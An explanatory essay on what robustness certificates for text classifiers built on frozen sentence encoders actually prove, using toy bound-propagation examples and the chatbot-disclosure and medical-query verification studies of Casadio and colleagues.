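# What robustness certificates for classifiers over frozen sentence encoders guarantee

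## The text classifier and the part of it that is verified

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed number of classes, such as spam or not spam, or medical question or other question. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their answers by arithmetic using constants, called weights, learned from training examples. They do well on average but can fail on a misspelt or reworded version of a sentence they classified correctly. Testing finds some of these failures but cannot rule out the rest, because nobody can try every wording. Neural network verification aims to rule them out using a tool called a verifier, which tries to prove mathematically that a trained network's answer stays the same for every input in a set. This proof is called a robustness certificate.

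Researchers have issued certificates of this kind for text classifiers, but in much of that work the proof covers only the classifier's last and smallest component. Following one sentence through the classifier shows which component that is.

### From a sentence to a class

The question "Are you a robot?" matters to chatbot makers because lawmakers have proposed requiring chatbots to admit what they are when a user asks. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) presented a tool that trains classifiers to recognise this question and prepares them for verification. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) used the tool in a much larger study. The sizes below come from that study's set-up.

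Networks do arithmetic on numbers, so a program called a tokeniser first splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with its number in that vocabulary. The words in "Are you a robot?" are common, but if the last word is mistyped as "robt", the vocabulary is unlikely to include it, and the tokeniser has to build it from shorter pieces. One missing letter can therefore change both the numbers and how many there are.

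The numbers go into the sentence encoder, E. The larger study uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small relative of the language model BERT with about 22 million weights. It is a transformer, so it looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each piece of text and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, six in this model. In each layer, a step called self-attention mixes information from all the pieces into each piece's vector, in proportions computed from the vectors themselves. By the last layer, the vector that started out as "robot" depends on the whole sentence.

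That still leaves one vector per piece, so longer sentences have more vectors. Pooling reduces them to a single vector of fixed length. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) tried three methods: taking the output at a special marker, the largest value in each coordinate, or the mean. It made the mean the default. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 also uses the mean and then rescales the result to length 1, according to the specification table published with priyaganesh2050's mirror copy of the model, *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*. The result is the embedding E(s), a list of 384 numbers for any sentence s. The model drops any text beyond 256 pieces, so a question at the end of a long message may have no effect on the embedding.

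Encoders of this type are useful because their training tends to place sentences with similar meanings close together. In one scheme that Reimers and Gurevych describe, the network receives a sentence along with a related and an unrelated one, and training adjusts the weights until the related sentence's embedding is nearer to the first sentence's than the unrelated one's is. The scheme does not limit how far a typo can move an embedding.

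E also includes more than its weights. In the official repository of Sentence Transformers' *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, the tokeniser, vocabulary and pooling settings are stored in separate files alongside 90.9 megabytes of weights. Editing any of these three can change a sentence's embedding without changing the weights.

Before classification, Casadio and colleagues shorten the embedding with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most and keeps only the coordinates along those directions. Having fewer inputs makes the later proofs faster and tighter. In the larger study, this step reduces the embedding from 384 numbers to 30. Once the directions are fixed, the step is a linear formula, and it is simplest to count it as part of E.

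The last component is the classifier head N, which makes the full system N(E(s)). The head has 30 inputs, a layer of 128 neurons and 2 outputs. Each neuron in the middle layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, then applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs are scores for "asks whether it is talking to a machine" and "asks something else", and the higher score determines the class. The head has 30 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 2 + 2 = 4,226 weights and constants, which Casadio and colleagues round to the order of ten thousand. The encoder is about five thousand times larger than the head.

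### Why the encoder stays frozen and the proof stops at the head

Developers freeze the encoder's weights mostly because training then takes less data and computation. The R-U-A-Robot dataset, from which the example comes, has 6,800 sentences, which is not much for adjusting the encoder's 22 million weights but plenty for a head with a few thousand. With E frozen, a developer computes each embedding once, stores it, and trains the head on the stored vectors. The same encoder can serve any number of heads. In their tool paper, Casadio and colleagues report an average accuracy of 93% for a two-layer network on this dataset, which is high enough to make the network worth certifying. Freezing also keeps the sentences' embeddings fixed relative to the regions being verified. These regions are sets of embeddings, and they would not update if further training changed E.

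The tool paper calls verifying the whole system at once the ideal but rules it out because of size. The base version of BERT has around 110 million weights, and the strongest verifier of 2023, α,β-CROWN, could handle networks of a few hundred thousand nodes. That limit has since risen. The larger study credits the same verifier with handling convolutional networks (a type common in image recognition) of about 10 million weights, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has only about twice as many. The developers of α,β-CROWN also say that its bounding method supports transformers, in a description reproduced by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, their report on the annual contest that α,β-CROWN won. The number of weights therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

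Self-attention probably accounts for more of the looseness in the bounds. A verifier computes with ranges instead of single numbers, and a weighted sum with constant weights is easy to compute on ranges. In self-attention the weights depend on the input, as the vectors do, so the verifier has to multiply one range by another and can lose the connection between them. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x times x lies between 0 and 1, but a calculation that treats the two factors as unrelated gives −1 to 1. Each later layer then starts from ranges that are already too wide.

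Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, give this build-up of error as one of two reasons for verifying only the head. They study guardrail classifiers, which screen a large language model's inputs or outputs. Their other reason is that text is discrete. Adding 0.01 to the brightness of every pixel in a photograph still gives a photograph, so "all images within 0.01 of this one" is a sensible set, and it is continuous, as most verifiers require. No sentence lies 0.01 away from "Are you a robot?". The tokeniser's numbers don't help either, because they only identify tokens, and tokens with adjacent numbers need not be related.

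Embeddings formally avoid the difficulty because they are vectors, and one can draw a continuous region around a vector. But an encoder that accepts at most 256 tokens from a finite vocabulary can produce only finitely many embeddings, while any region of positive volume contains infinitely many points, almost all of which correspond to no sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. They also use the term for cases where the encoder places sentences with different meanings close together.

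### What the verifier is asked, and how it answers

The property in question is local robustness. Take a region S of embeddings and a class c. The head N is robust on S if c gets the highest score at every point of S:

N_c(x) > N_j(x) for every x in S and every class j other than c.

The claim is called "local" because it covers only S. Accuracy, by comparison, is measured on a finite list of test sentences.

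S is usually a box, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. An ε-ball around an embedding is the set of all points at distance ε or less from it. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, the ball is a box with sides of length 2ε, also called an ε-cube. Boxes fit a cloud of embeddings loosely, but all verifiers accept them and they take almost no computation to build. The box around a sentence and six variants of it spans the smallest to the largest value in each coordinate. The convex hull, the tightest convex shape around the same points, takes too much computation in this many dimensions.

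Under the competition rules that Ladner and colleagues set out, a verifier receives a network, a specification and a time limit. The specification has a precondition on the input (x lies in this box) and a postcondition on the output. By convention, the two together describe a counterexample, which is a point in the box where some other class scores at least as high as c. If the verifier proves that no such point exists, the head is robust on the box. Otherwise, it returns such a point, gives up or runs out of time. A correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, giving up earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The convention can be confusing because "SAT" or "true" in this literature means that a counterexample exists, so the head is not robust on the box.

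A complete verifier settles every such question if it has enough time. Marabou, one of the tools in the larger study, is complete for ReLU networks. It turns the network into linear inequalities with case distinctions and searches through the cases. An incomplete verifier, such as ERAN in the same study, may return "unknown" even for a head that is robust. The user may therefore miss certificates that a slower tool might have found, but the certificates an incomplete verifier does produce are just as valid.

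Tools of both sorts rely on bound propagation, which means pushing the limits on the input through the network one layer at a time. Suppose a toy head has two inputs, x₁ between 0.2 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, and a single ReLU neuron:

z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, h = max(0, z).

The lowest z combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂, which gives 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.4. The highest is 1.2 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. After ReLU, h lies between 0 and 0.6. If class c leads the other class by 1 − h, its lead is at least 0.4 everywhere in the box, which proves that the classifier predicts c at all of the infinitely many points there.

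Kezins and colleagues need only the first half of this calculation, because their head has no middle layer. It forms one weighted sum of the inputs and applies a sigmoid, a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Over a box with limits lᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest value of the sum is

z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

where the wᵢ are the weights and b is the constant. Since the sigmoid only rises, comparing its value at z_min with the decision threshold settles the entire box, exactly and in a single pass over the coordinates.

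This no longer holds when the head has middle layers. Suppose the toy head has a second neuron, h₂ = max(0, z + 0.2), and the lead of class c is 0.3 − h + h₂. The second neuron is never smaller than the first, so the true lead never drops below 0.3. But interval limits are computed for each neuron separately. With h at most 0.6 and h₂ at least 0, the lowest lead comes out as 0.3 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.3, so the verdict is "unknown".

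Linear bound propagation, the method behind α,β-CROWN, keeps more of the connection by bounding each neuron with a straight line in z. On the range from −0.4 to 0.6, h never rises above 0.6z + 0.24, and h₂ never falls below z + 0.2. Substituting both lines into the lead gives a lower bound of 0.26 + 0.4z, which is smallest at z = −0.4, where it equals 0.10. This is well below the true minimum of 0.3, but the proof only has to show that the lead is positive.

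If bounding with lines also fails, the verifier can split a neuron into its two cases, a technique called branch and bound. For z ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the lead is 0.3 + h₂, which is at least 0.3. For z ≥ 0, both neurons are active, the z cancels, and the lead is exactly 0.5. Splitting recovers the true minimum but doubles the number of problems to solve. A head with 128 ReLU neurons has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of cases. In a small box, most neurons stay on one side of zero and need no split, which is one reason small boxes are much easier to verify than large ones.

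Both the method and its results concern vectors. Kezins and colleagues applied their formula to classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, with boxes around the internal vectors of 10,000 toxic texts, and every configuration of boxes contained a point that the head would classify as non-toxic. They call these points safety holes but concede that they cannot turn such a point back into a prompt, and a point that no prompt produces would harm nobody. The same doubt applies to a successful proof, because it covers the vectors in a box, while the user wanted to know about typos and paraphrases. When a paper reports that a text classifier is verified, it is therefore unclear what has been proved about texts.

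## A worked example of what a proof about the head says about sentences

A head with only two inputs is small enough to check by hand. Suppose an encoder turns every sentence into a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and the head answers "asks about identity" whenever

2x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0

and "asks something else" otherwise. Call the left-hand side the score. A developer wants the system to recognise the question "Are you a robot?" in any wording, so the developer embeds four wordings and draws the smallest box that contains all four embeddings. The sentences in the table are examples that Casadio and colleagues give, but the coordinates are fictional.

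| Sentence | Embedding | In the box? | Score | Head's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are you a robot? | (0.6, 0.5) | yes | 0.7 | asks about identity |
| Am I speaking with a person? | (0.45, 0.35) | yes | 0.25 | asks about identity |
| Aren't you a chatbot? | (0.8, 0.3) | yes | 0.9 | asks about identity |
| Am i texting to a real human? | (0.4, 0.6) | yes | 0.4 | asks about identity |
| I'm a man, what about you? | (0.3, 0.2) | no | −0.2 | asks something else |
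| Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone? | (0.5, 0.4) | yes | 0.4 | asks about identity |

The first four rows are the developer's four wordings. Their x₁ runs from 0.4 to 0.8 and their x₂ from 0.3 to 0.6, so the box is S = [0.4, 0.8] × [0.3, 0.6]. Both weights are positive, so the score is lowest where both coordinates are smallest, at (0.4, 0.3). The score there is 0.8 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.1. This is above zero, which proves that the head classifies every point of S as "asks about identity".

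The developer had not seen the last two sentences. "I'm a man, what about you?" asks what the listener is, but its embedding lies outside S and the head misclassifies it. The final sentence came from Vicuna, a chatbot that Casadio and colleagues used to reword "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?". Vicuna's version asks instead whether someone enjoys conversation. In the example, its embedding lies inside S, and the head labels it as a question about identity.

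Neither mistake contradicts the proof. The first occurs at a point outside the box, where the proof does not apply. At the second point, the head gives the answer the verifier proved it would give.

### The theorem and the texts it applies to

Written out in full, the theorem is:

for every text s, if E(s) lies in S, then N(E(s)) = c.

It takes one step to prove. The verifier has shown that N(x) = c for every x in S, and E(s) is one of those x. The argument uses nothing about E except that it is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same vector for the same text. (With a randomised encoder, a sentence could land in S on one run and miss it on the next.)

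The theorem therefore holds whether the encoder is good or bad. Suppose a fault makes the encoder return (0.5, 0.4) for every input. Every text then lands in S, and the system classifies recipes and train timetables as questions about identity, as the theorem requires. If the fault makes the encoder return (0, 0) instead, the theorem is still true, but no text lands in S for it to apply to. The head, the box and the proof are the same in the working system and both broken ones. Only the encoder E differs, and the verifier never examined it.

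What the user lacks is the preimage of S, the set of all texts whose embeddings land in it:

E⁻¹(S) = {s : E(s) is in S}.

Most points of S are not the embedding of any sentence, but the preimage is still a well-defined set. It is easy to test whether a given text belongs to it by running the encoder and comparing each coordinate with its two limits, which takes 60 comparisons for an embedding of 30 numbers. Listing the whole set is much harder, because even a vocabulary of 1,000 pieces would allow 10⁷⁶⁸ sequences of 256 pieces, and nobody has a rule that picks out the members by their wording.

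*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the oldest benchmark in neural network verification, ACAS Xu, a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding a collision. Its five inputs are measurements such as the distance, angle and relative speed of the other aircraft. One property its engineers specified concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and closing in. That situation can be written as an interval for each measurement, and anyone who knows the units can tell from the intervals what situation they describe. The coordinates of a sentence embedding have no units and no individual meaning, so a box drawn on them doesn't describe any kind of sentence that a person could recognise.

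### Constancy, containment and correctness

The phrase "verified robust to paraphrases" combines three claims. The verifier proves only one of them, local robustness, which means that N is constant on S.

Let P be the perturbation set, for instance every rewording of a sentence that a stated rule can produce. The containment condition is that E(s) lies in S for every s in P. In the toy example, this condition fails if P includes "I'm a man, what about you?".

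A box drawn around real paraphrases is guaranteed to contain only the paraphrases used to draw it. Suppose the developer picked the four wordings at random from a large stock and then picks a fifth in the same way. Each of the five is equally likely to have the smallest x₁, and equally likely to have the largest, so (ignoring ties) the fifth falls outside the box's x₁ range with probability 2/5. More examples reduce the chance for any single coordinate, but real embeddings have many coordinates, and a paraphrase is outside the box if it leaves the range of just one of them.

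Before verifying their guardrail classifiers, Kezins and colleagues drew one box around the internal vectors of 9,900 toxic texts and checked how many of 100 other toxic texts from the same dataset fell inside it. The box contained 83% of the new texts with GPT-2 and 23% with Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have thousands of coordinates. The researchers also note that a kind of harm missing from the original texts, such as encouragement of self-harm, gets no certificate.

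The remaining claim is correctness, meaning that every text that lands in S belongs to class c. No verifier can settle this, because it depends on what the texts mean. Casadio and colleagues therefore warn against telling users that a sentence belongs to a class because its embedding lies in a region verified for that class. They trace the failures to two assumptions, that the encoder keeps sentences with different meanings away from the paraphrases and that the program generating the paraphrases preserves the original meaning. If the second assumption is false, the box will include sentences with the wrong meaning, like Vicuna's, because it has to contain every sentence used to draw it.

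Even simple typo rules can do this. One rule in the study deletes a letter from inside a word of three or more letters. It can turn "robot" into "rbot", "robt" or "root", and "Are you a root?" is a grammatical sentence with a different meaning. A person has to decide whether it should still count as a question about identity.

The harm from this kind of error depends on which class the developer verified. A harmless sentence gets blocked if S is a region of dangerous requests, which is a nuisance, but if S is a region of safe requests, a dangerous sentence gets through with what looks like a mathematical guarantee of its safety. Developers have to test on examples to estimate how often regions contain such sentences and how often new paraphrases fall inside them.

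Some of the three claims can hold while others fail. The encoder that returns (0.5, 0.4) for every input satisfies constancy and containment but fails on correctness. Shrinking S to the single point (0.6, 0.5) would probably leave only "Are you a robot?" in the region. That sentence is correctly labelled, so correctness would hold, but containment would fail for almost any other wording.

### Combining the head proof with a claim about the encoder

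An end-to-end certificate follows from two of the claims:

1. for every x in S, N(x) = c (the head proof);
2. for every s in P, E(s) is in S (the containment condition);
3. therefore, for every s in P, N(E(s)) = c.

The system therefore gives every text in P the same class. For that class to be correct, every text in P must also belong to c. This is a weaker requirement than correctness over the whole preimage of S.

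Engineers call this pattern assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove that one component behaves well if its inputs satisfy some condition A, and then prove that the component supplying those inputs guarantees A. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies this reasoning to autonomous systems in which a neural network supplies information to conventional software. Here the head is the first component, the encoder supplies its inputs, and A is "the embedding lies in S", so a head-only certificate provides only the first of the two proofs.

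*Vehicle* (2024), which presents a specification language for programs that contain neural networks, splits the proof in a similar way. One lemma shows that the trained network has some property stated in terms of vectors. Another shows that any network with that property, combined with the embedding function, does what the user wanted in the original problem.

For text, that second lemma amounts to the containment condition. If every text in P lands in S, any head that is constant on S gives the right result. If even one text in P lands outside S, some head is constant on S and still wrong about that text, as the toy head is about "I'm a man, what about you?" The lemma is easy to prove when the embedding function only rescales a few measurements. For a sentence classifier, the embedding function is a transformer with 22 million weights, so the missing lemma is much harder to prove than the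 one the verifier has proved.

A larger region makes containment easier to satisfy, and the box S is smaller than it needs to be. A sentence encoded at (0.9, 0.1) lies outside S but scores 0.9, so the head still classifies it correctly. The largest usable S contains every point with a positive score. *Assumption Generation* calls this kind of choice the weakest assumption, because it restricts the verified component no more than necessary. But the head proof is then trivial, since S is by definition the region where the head answers c, and "E(s) lies in S" means the same as "the system classifies s as c". All the difficulty is then in proving containment, and no choice of region removes the need to know where the encoder puts the texts.

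Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, faced the same choice with images. They verified the last layers of an Audi network that computes where a car should steer next. Their theorem requires a region that contains the earlier layers' output for every possible image. Such a region can be too loose for the proof to succeed, so they also built one from the values that each neuron took on the training images. The user may accept the resulting proof on the condition that a monitor gives a warning whenever a value leaves the region while the car is driving. Under that condition, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but they could not rule out that it suggests going straight ahead.

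### What the proof adds to running the system

For a text classifier, copying the monitor adds no information about the label. It would mean embedding each incoming text and treating the answer as certified if the embedding lies in a verified region. But once the system has computed E(s), it can run N on that vector directly, which takes negligible time next to running the encoder because the head has only a few thousand weights. Running N gives the answer whether or not E(s) lies in S, and the proof implies only that the answer is c when it does. The proof also gives no reason to think that a label is more likely to be correct inside S, as Vicuna's sentence at (0.5, 0.4) illustrates.

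Membership also establishes that vectors near E(s) and inside S get the same class as E(s). Slightly reworded versions of s are guaranteed that class only if their embeddings also lie in S, which is the containment condition again.

Monitors are more useful when the guarantee concerns something that hasn't happened yet. In *Assumption Generation*, the verified component is a model of the system's behaviour over a sequence of actions, so an assumption violated now can warn of an unsafe state several steps later. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) also considers physical systems with neural network controllers, where a safety proof may stop applying because its assumptions no longer hold. Its monitors estimate the probability that each assumption holds and combine the estimates into a level of confidence in the guarantee.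 A classifier head gives its answer at once, so there are no later steps to predict.

Cheng and colleagues give a different reason for monitoring, which does carry over to text. They argue that a value outside the recorded range may mean that the training data were incomplete or that the system is operating in conditions it was not designed for, and that engineers should watch for this whether or not they verify anything. A sentence classifier could likewise flag texts that fall outside every box, and the flag would work equally well if the boxes had never been used in verification.

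The proof is no more useful for texts that the developer already has, because the developer can simply run the system to see how it classifies "Aren't you a chatbot?". For example, Kezins and colleagues found the safety holes they reported when they ran their classifiers on the texts used to build the boxes. Some known toxic texts had scores as low as 0.002 to 0.070, far below the thresholds for calling a text toxic. A single box drawn around all the texts has to contain these points too, so it could not have been verified. The developers could have learned this by classifying the 10,000 texts, without any verification method.

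Running the whole system on every text in a small perturbation set proves more than the head-only certificate does. Under the rule described above, deleting one inner letter from "Are you a robot?" gives exactly five texts, one each from "are" and "you" and three from "robot". If the system classifies all five as questions about identity, the developer has an end-to-end certificate for that set. It covers the tokeniser and the encoder as well as the head, because all three ran on every text.

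This method fails because perturbation sets grow too quickly. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five acceptable synonyms, each position has six options, counting the original word, and the sentence has 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 versions. A machine that classifies 1,000 texts a second would need about 17 hours to check them. That might be tolerable for one important sentence, but 3,400 such sentences would take about six and a half years. A twenty-word sentence would have about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ versions, which would take the same machine more than 100,000 years.

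A proof would be worth having for these sets, and the head proof would settle all 60 million versions at once if their embeddings were all in S. But the developer would have to establish that without embedding every version, which would take nearly as long as classifying them all because the encoder does almost all the computation either way. Embedding a random sample is much faster and can support a statement about probability, but it doesn't show that every version is in S. So the head proof gives new information about a text only if nobody has run the system on it and some other argument has already shown that its embedding is in S.

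### Reasons for proving the head anyway

Developers still produce head-only certificates, sometimes as the main argument for a design. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) studies safety heads, which are small classifiers attached to a language model to flag harmful inputs. A certificate here means that the head's prediction stays the same under any change to the embedding up to a fixed size. A change to the training method raised the share of toxic comments with a certificate from 41% to 59%. A plain logistic regression on averaged embeddings detected harmful inputs at least as well on every measure, but Thapliyal concludes that the more elaborate head is worth having for its certificates, which simpler classifiers do not provide.

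That claim seems too strong. A logistic regression has the same form as the head that Kezins and colleagues verified, so their formula certifies it exactly over any box of averaged embeddings. The larger problem is that neither certificate shows which edits to a text keep its embedding within the permitted distance.

Casadio and colleagues defend such certificates because they cover infinitely many unseen input vectors. This is an advantage over testing, since the theorem holds for every text whose embedding lies in S, including texts that an attacker has not yet written, and no finite test can establish that. But covering many vectors does not imply covering many texts. Casadio and colleagues themselves observe that a verifier could succeed on every region even if none of the regions contained an unseen sentence.

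A more modest benefit of covering a continuous region is protection against small numerical errors, since the same encoder may give slightly different vectors on different hardware or with less precise arithmetic. In the toy example, widening the box by δ on every side lowers the smallest score from 0.1 to 0.1 − 3δ, which stays positive as long as δ is below about 0.033. Numerical errors smaller than that in each coordinate therefore can't change the head's answer on the four original wordings. This benefit is easier to establish because a known limit on the error is enough to show that the vectors stay inside the widened box, so the developer doesn't have to reason about language.

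A second defence is that the proof makes the classifier auditable. Kezins and colleagues argue that their method gives safety auditors reproducible results without any change to the classifier. An outsider with the weights and the limits of the box can repeat the calculation, but it is less clear what they can conclude about texts, whether the proof succeeds or fails. If the constant in the toy head is changed from −1 to −1.2, all four original wordings still get the right answer, with scores of 0.5, 0.05, 0.7 and 0.2, but the corner (0.4, 0.3) now scores −0.1 and the proof fails. The auditor has found a real weakness only if some wording of the question lands near that corner, and the audit cannot establish whether one does.

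The best reason to prove a guarantee for the head is that someone may later supply the other half of the argument, a limit on how much the encoder can magnify a change to its input. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) does this for images. It states that a guarantee on the encoder's output is not sufficient, because attackers alter the image and not the vector, and it uses such a limit to convert that guarantee into one on the image.

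*REaaS* (2023) applies the same idea to an encoder offered as a service. A provider runs a pretrained image encoder, and a client trains a classifier on its output. For each image, the client calculates how far the vector can move before the classifier's answer might change, and sends that distance to the provider, which doesn't need to see the classifier. The provider returns a second distance, and any change to the image smaller than this moves the vector by less than the client's limit. This guarantee is a containment condition, and the client's proof about the head determines how strong it has to be.

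When one party has both the encoder and the head, proving something about the head in advance is less useful. Suppose a later analysis of the toy encoder shows that every text in P lands in the box [0.35, 0.7] × [0.35, 0.6]. The old proof does not cover this box, which extends beyond S on the left. But the lowest score on the new box is 0.7 + 0.35 − 1 = 0.05, and this one-line calculation certifies all of P, so the box drawn around four paraphrases is no longer needed. Once someone has bounded the encoder's output, checking the head usually takes little computation.

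The image methods also have an advantage because the size of a change to an image is easy to define. For text, someone first has to choose a measure, such as the number of edited characters. A proven limit on how far each edit can move the embedding (a Lipschitz constant) would then supply the containment condition.

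## Verified classifiers for chatbot disclosure and medical queries

A developer who has no proven limit on the encoder can still estimate how often the containment condition holds by generating new variants of known sentences, embedding them, and counting how many land in the verified regions. Casadio and colleagues did this for two classifiers meant as safety filters for a chatbot. One recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions, which a chatbot may have to decline. In the journal version of the study, published in 2025, they argue that anyone who verifies a text classifier should report these counts alongside the share of regions verified. Their results support this, because the regions easiest to verify held almost no new sentences.

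### The questions, the boxes and the thirty inputs

The R-U-A-Robot dataset has 6,800 sentences from templates, crowd workers and existing collections. A chatbot should disclose what it is in reply to 2,720 of them and need not in reply to 3,400. The remaining 680 are unclear. Casadio and colleagues count the unclear ones as questions about identity because they would rather have a chatbot disclose too often than too rarely. A fifth of the sentences in that class may therefore not call for disclosure. The medical dataset has 2,917 questions from Reddit forums such as r/AskDocs, and 1,417 of them are medical. The medical questions were graded by risk, but few received the higher grades, so Casadio and colleagues merged the grades into one class.

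Several programs generate variants of these questions. Some rules imitate typing errors by inserting, deleting, replacing, swapping or repeating a letter. Others delete, repeat or reorder words, change the tense or number of a verb, or add a negation, which turns "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" into "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?". Language models reword whole sentences. The early experiments use Polyjuice, which was trained on pairs of related sentences, and the later ones use Vicuna, which was prompted to rephrase each sentence five times.

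Each question in the class of interest then gets its own box around the embeddings of the question and its variants.

The boxes have 30 dimensions, like the shortened embeddings that the head receives. In their tool paper, Casadio and colleagues rotate the embeddings before the principal component analysis so that the directions in which the data vary most line up with the coordinate axes, which makes the boxes fit more tightly. The verification results in the tool paper and the larger study are identical for the same kinds of head and box, so the larger study presumably used the same procedure.

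Neither operation is part of the network that the verifier checks, yet both affect which texts a box contains. A box sets limits in 30 directions of the original 384-dimensional space and none in the other 354. If two embeddings differ only in the dropped directions, the head receives the same input for both, so it assigns them the same class. Dropping directions makes it easier for both paraphrases and unrelated sentences to fall inside the box. The 30 directions also depend on the data the developer used to find them. Repeating the analysis with new sentences would give different coordinates, and the old limits, applied to them, would pick out different texts.

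### Small regions are easy to prove and nearly empty

Verifiability is the share of regions on which the verifier succeeds. Generalisability is the share of new, similar sentences whose embeddings fall inside the regions. Shrinking the regions raises verifiability, because the head's output is less likely to change within a small region, but lowers generalisability.

To show how strong this effect is, Casadio and colleagues drew ε-cubes of two sizes around the same questions, without using any variants. A cube with ε = 0.005 has sides of 0.01. Judging by the volumes in the study, the chatbot sentences span about 0.7 in a typical coordinate, so the small cube covers little more than 1% of that range. The larger cube, with ε = 0.05, covers about 14%.

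The table compares the cubes with boxes drawn around variants. An ordinary head learns only from the original sentences. The other heads learn through adversarial training, in which an algorithm repeatedly searches each region for the point the head gets most wrong and adjusts the head to classify it correctly. In the table, each of these heads learned from the regions in its own row. The results for the small cubes come from ERAN and the others from Marabou.

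| Dataset | Regions | Verified, ordinary head | Verified, trained head | New sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 98.22% | 1.95% |
| Chatbot | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 1.79% | 18.46% | 38.47% |
| Chatbot | Boxes around word-level variants | 11.69% | 45.12% | 47.67% |
| Medical | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | 99.60% | 0.09% |
| Medical | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 37.96% | 62.57% | 28.49% |
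| Medical | Boxes around Polyjuice variants | 61.57% | 82.24% | 28.74% |

The small cubes around 989 medical questions had the highest verifiability in the study, 99.60%, with about 985 of them passing. But all 989 together contained only ten of the 11,209 new sentences, so verifiability alone can mislead readers about how useful a certificate is. The researchers reasonably call results of this kind "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless".

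On the chatbot data, the boxes around variants do much better on both measures than cubes of similar volume. Adversarial training raises the share of proven word boxes from 11.69% to 45.12%, while test accuracy falls only from 93.57% to 92.37%. But generalisability here counts new sentences in every box, including boxes the verifier could not prove, and a user needs to know how many land in a proven box. The word boxes' generalisability is 47.67%. If a box's chance of being proven were unrelated to how many sentences it held, about 21.5% of new sentences (0.4767 × 0.4512) would land in proven word boxes. The two percentages alone are consistent with any share from 0 to 47.67%, since the sentences that land in boxes might all be in unproven ones or all in proven ones. The true share may well be below 21.5%, because larger boxes tend to hold more sentences and are harder to prove.

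The 47.67% is less impressive than the volume of the word boxes suggests. The researchers find it encouraging because the boxes together fill only about 6 parts in 10²³ of the space that the dataset spans, but in 30 dimensions even a wide box fills a tiny fraction of the space. A box with sides a seventh as long as the full range, a generous allowance for a typo, fills less than one part in 10²⁵.

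The share of boxes proved also depends on the verifier. For the same kind of head and the same word boxes, ERAN proved 10.75% and Marabou proved 45.12%. On the medical boxes drawn around Polyjuice variants, α,β-CROWN proved 88.41% and Marabou 82.24%. Marabou is complete, so with enough time it should have proved every box that α,β-CROWN did. Some of its failures were probably unfinished runs, which do not show that the head was wrong anywhere in the box.

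### How new the test sentences are

For the results in the table, Casadio and colleagues used the same original questions and programs to generate both the boxes and the new sentences that generalisability is measured on. The chatbot test set contains letter-level and word-level changes but no rewordings. The 47.67% therefore estimates generalisability only to typos and small grammatical slips in questions the developer already has. It does not measure generalisability to a question like "I'm a man, what about you?" when the developer has only "Are you a robot?".

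Some test sentences may duplicate the variants used to build the boxes. A sentence with one verb has only one negated form, so if the rule produces that form for both the box and the test set, the test sentence is certain to lie inside the box. Duplication can't explain the whole result, because the larger cubes use no variants and still contain 38.47% of the test sentences. This suggests that many of the edits barely move the embedding. The medical test set, by contrast, includes Polyjuice's rewordings, and the best boxes there contain only 28.74% of the test sentences.

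The later experiments add Vicuna's rewordings and count only sentences in proven boxes, which is closer to what a user needs. With the small encoder and an adversarially trained head, proven boxes contain 21.65% of the chatbot variants (9,530 of 44,013) and 70.6% of the medical ones (10,964 of 15,530). The medical boxes seem to offer real coverage of unseen text.

The sentences used to measure coverage, however, are probably the ones used to draw the boxes. The researchers drew the boxes around variants generated by changing letters, rewording with Vicuna and changing words. For the 989 medical questions, they report generating 4,945, 4,651 and 5,934 variants in these three ways, or 15,530 in total. For the chatbot questions, they report 14,450, 12,223 and 17,340, or 44,013 in total. Both totals exactly match the number of sentences used to measure coverage. Vicuna does not return the same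 number of usable rewordings each time, so a fresh test set would be very unlikely to match both.

If so, the share of these sentences in proven boxes has to be close to the share of boxes that the verifier proved, because a box contains every sentence used to draw it. For the medical data, the verifier proved 73.47% of the boxes. Before drawing the boxes, the researchers had also removed the 3.8% of variants whose embeddings were too far from the original's. Multiplying 73.47% by the remaining 96.2% gives 70.7%, almost exactly the reported 70.6%. The same calculation for the chatbot data gives 18.9%, somewhat below the reported 21.65%, possibly because a variant can also land in the box of a different question. On this reading, the 70.6% measures verifiability a second time and doesn't show how the boxes would do on new wordings.

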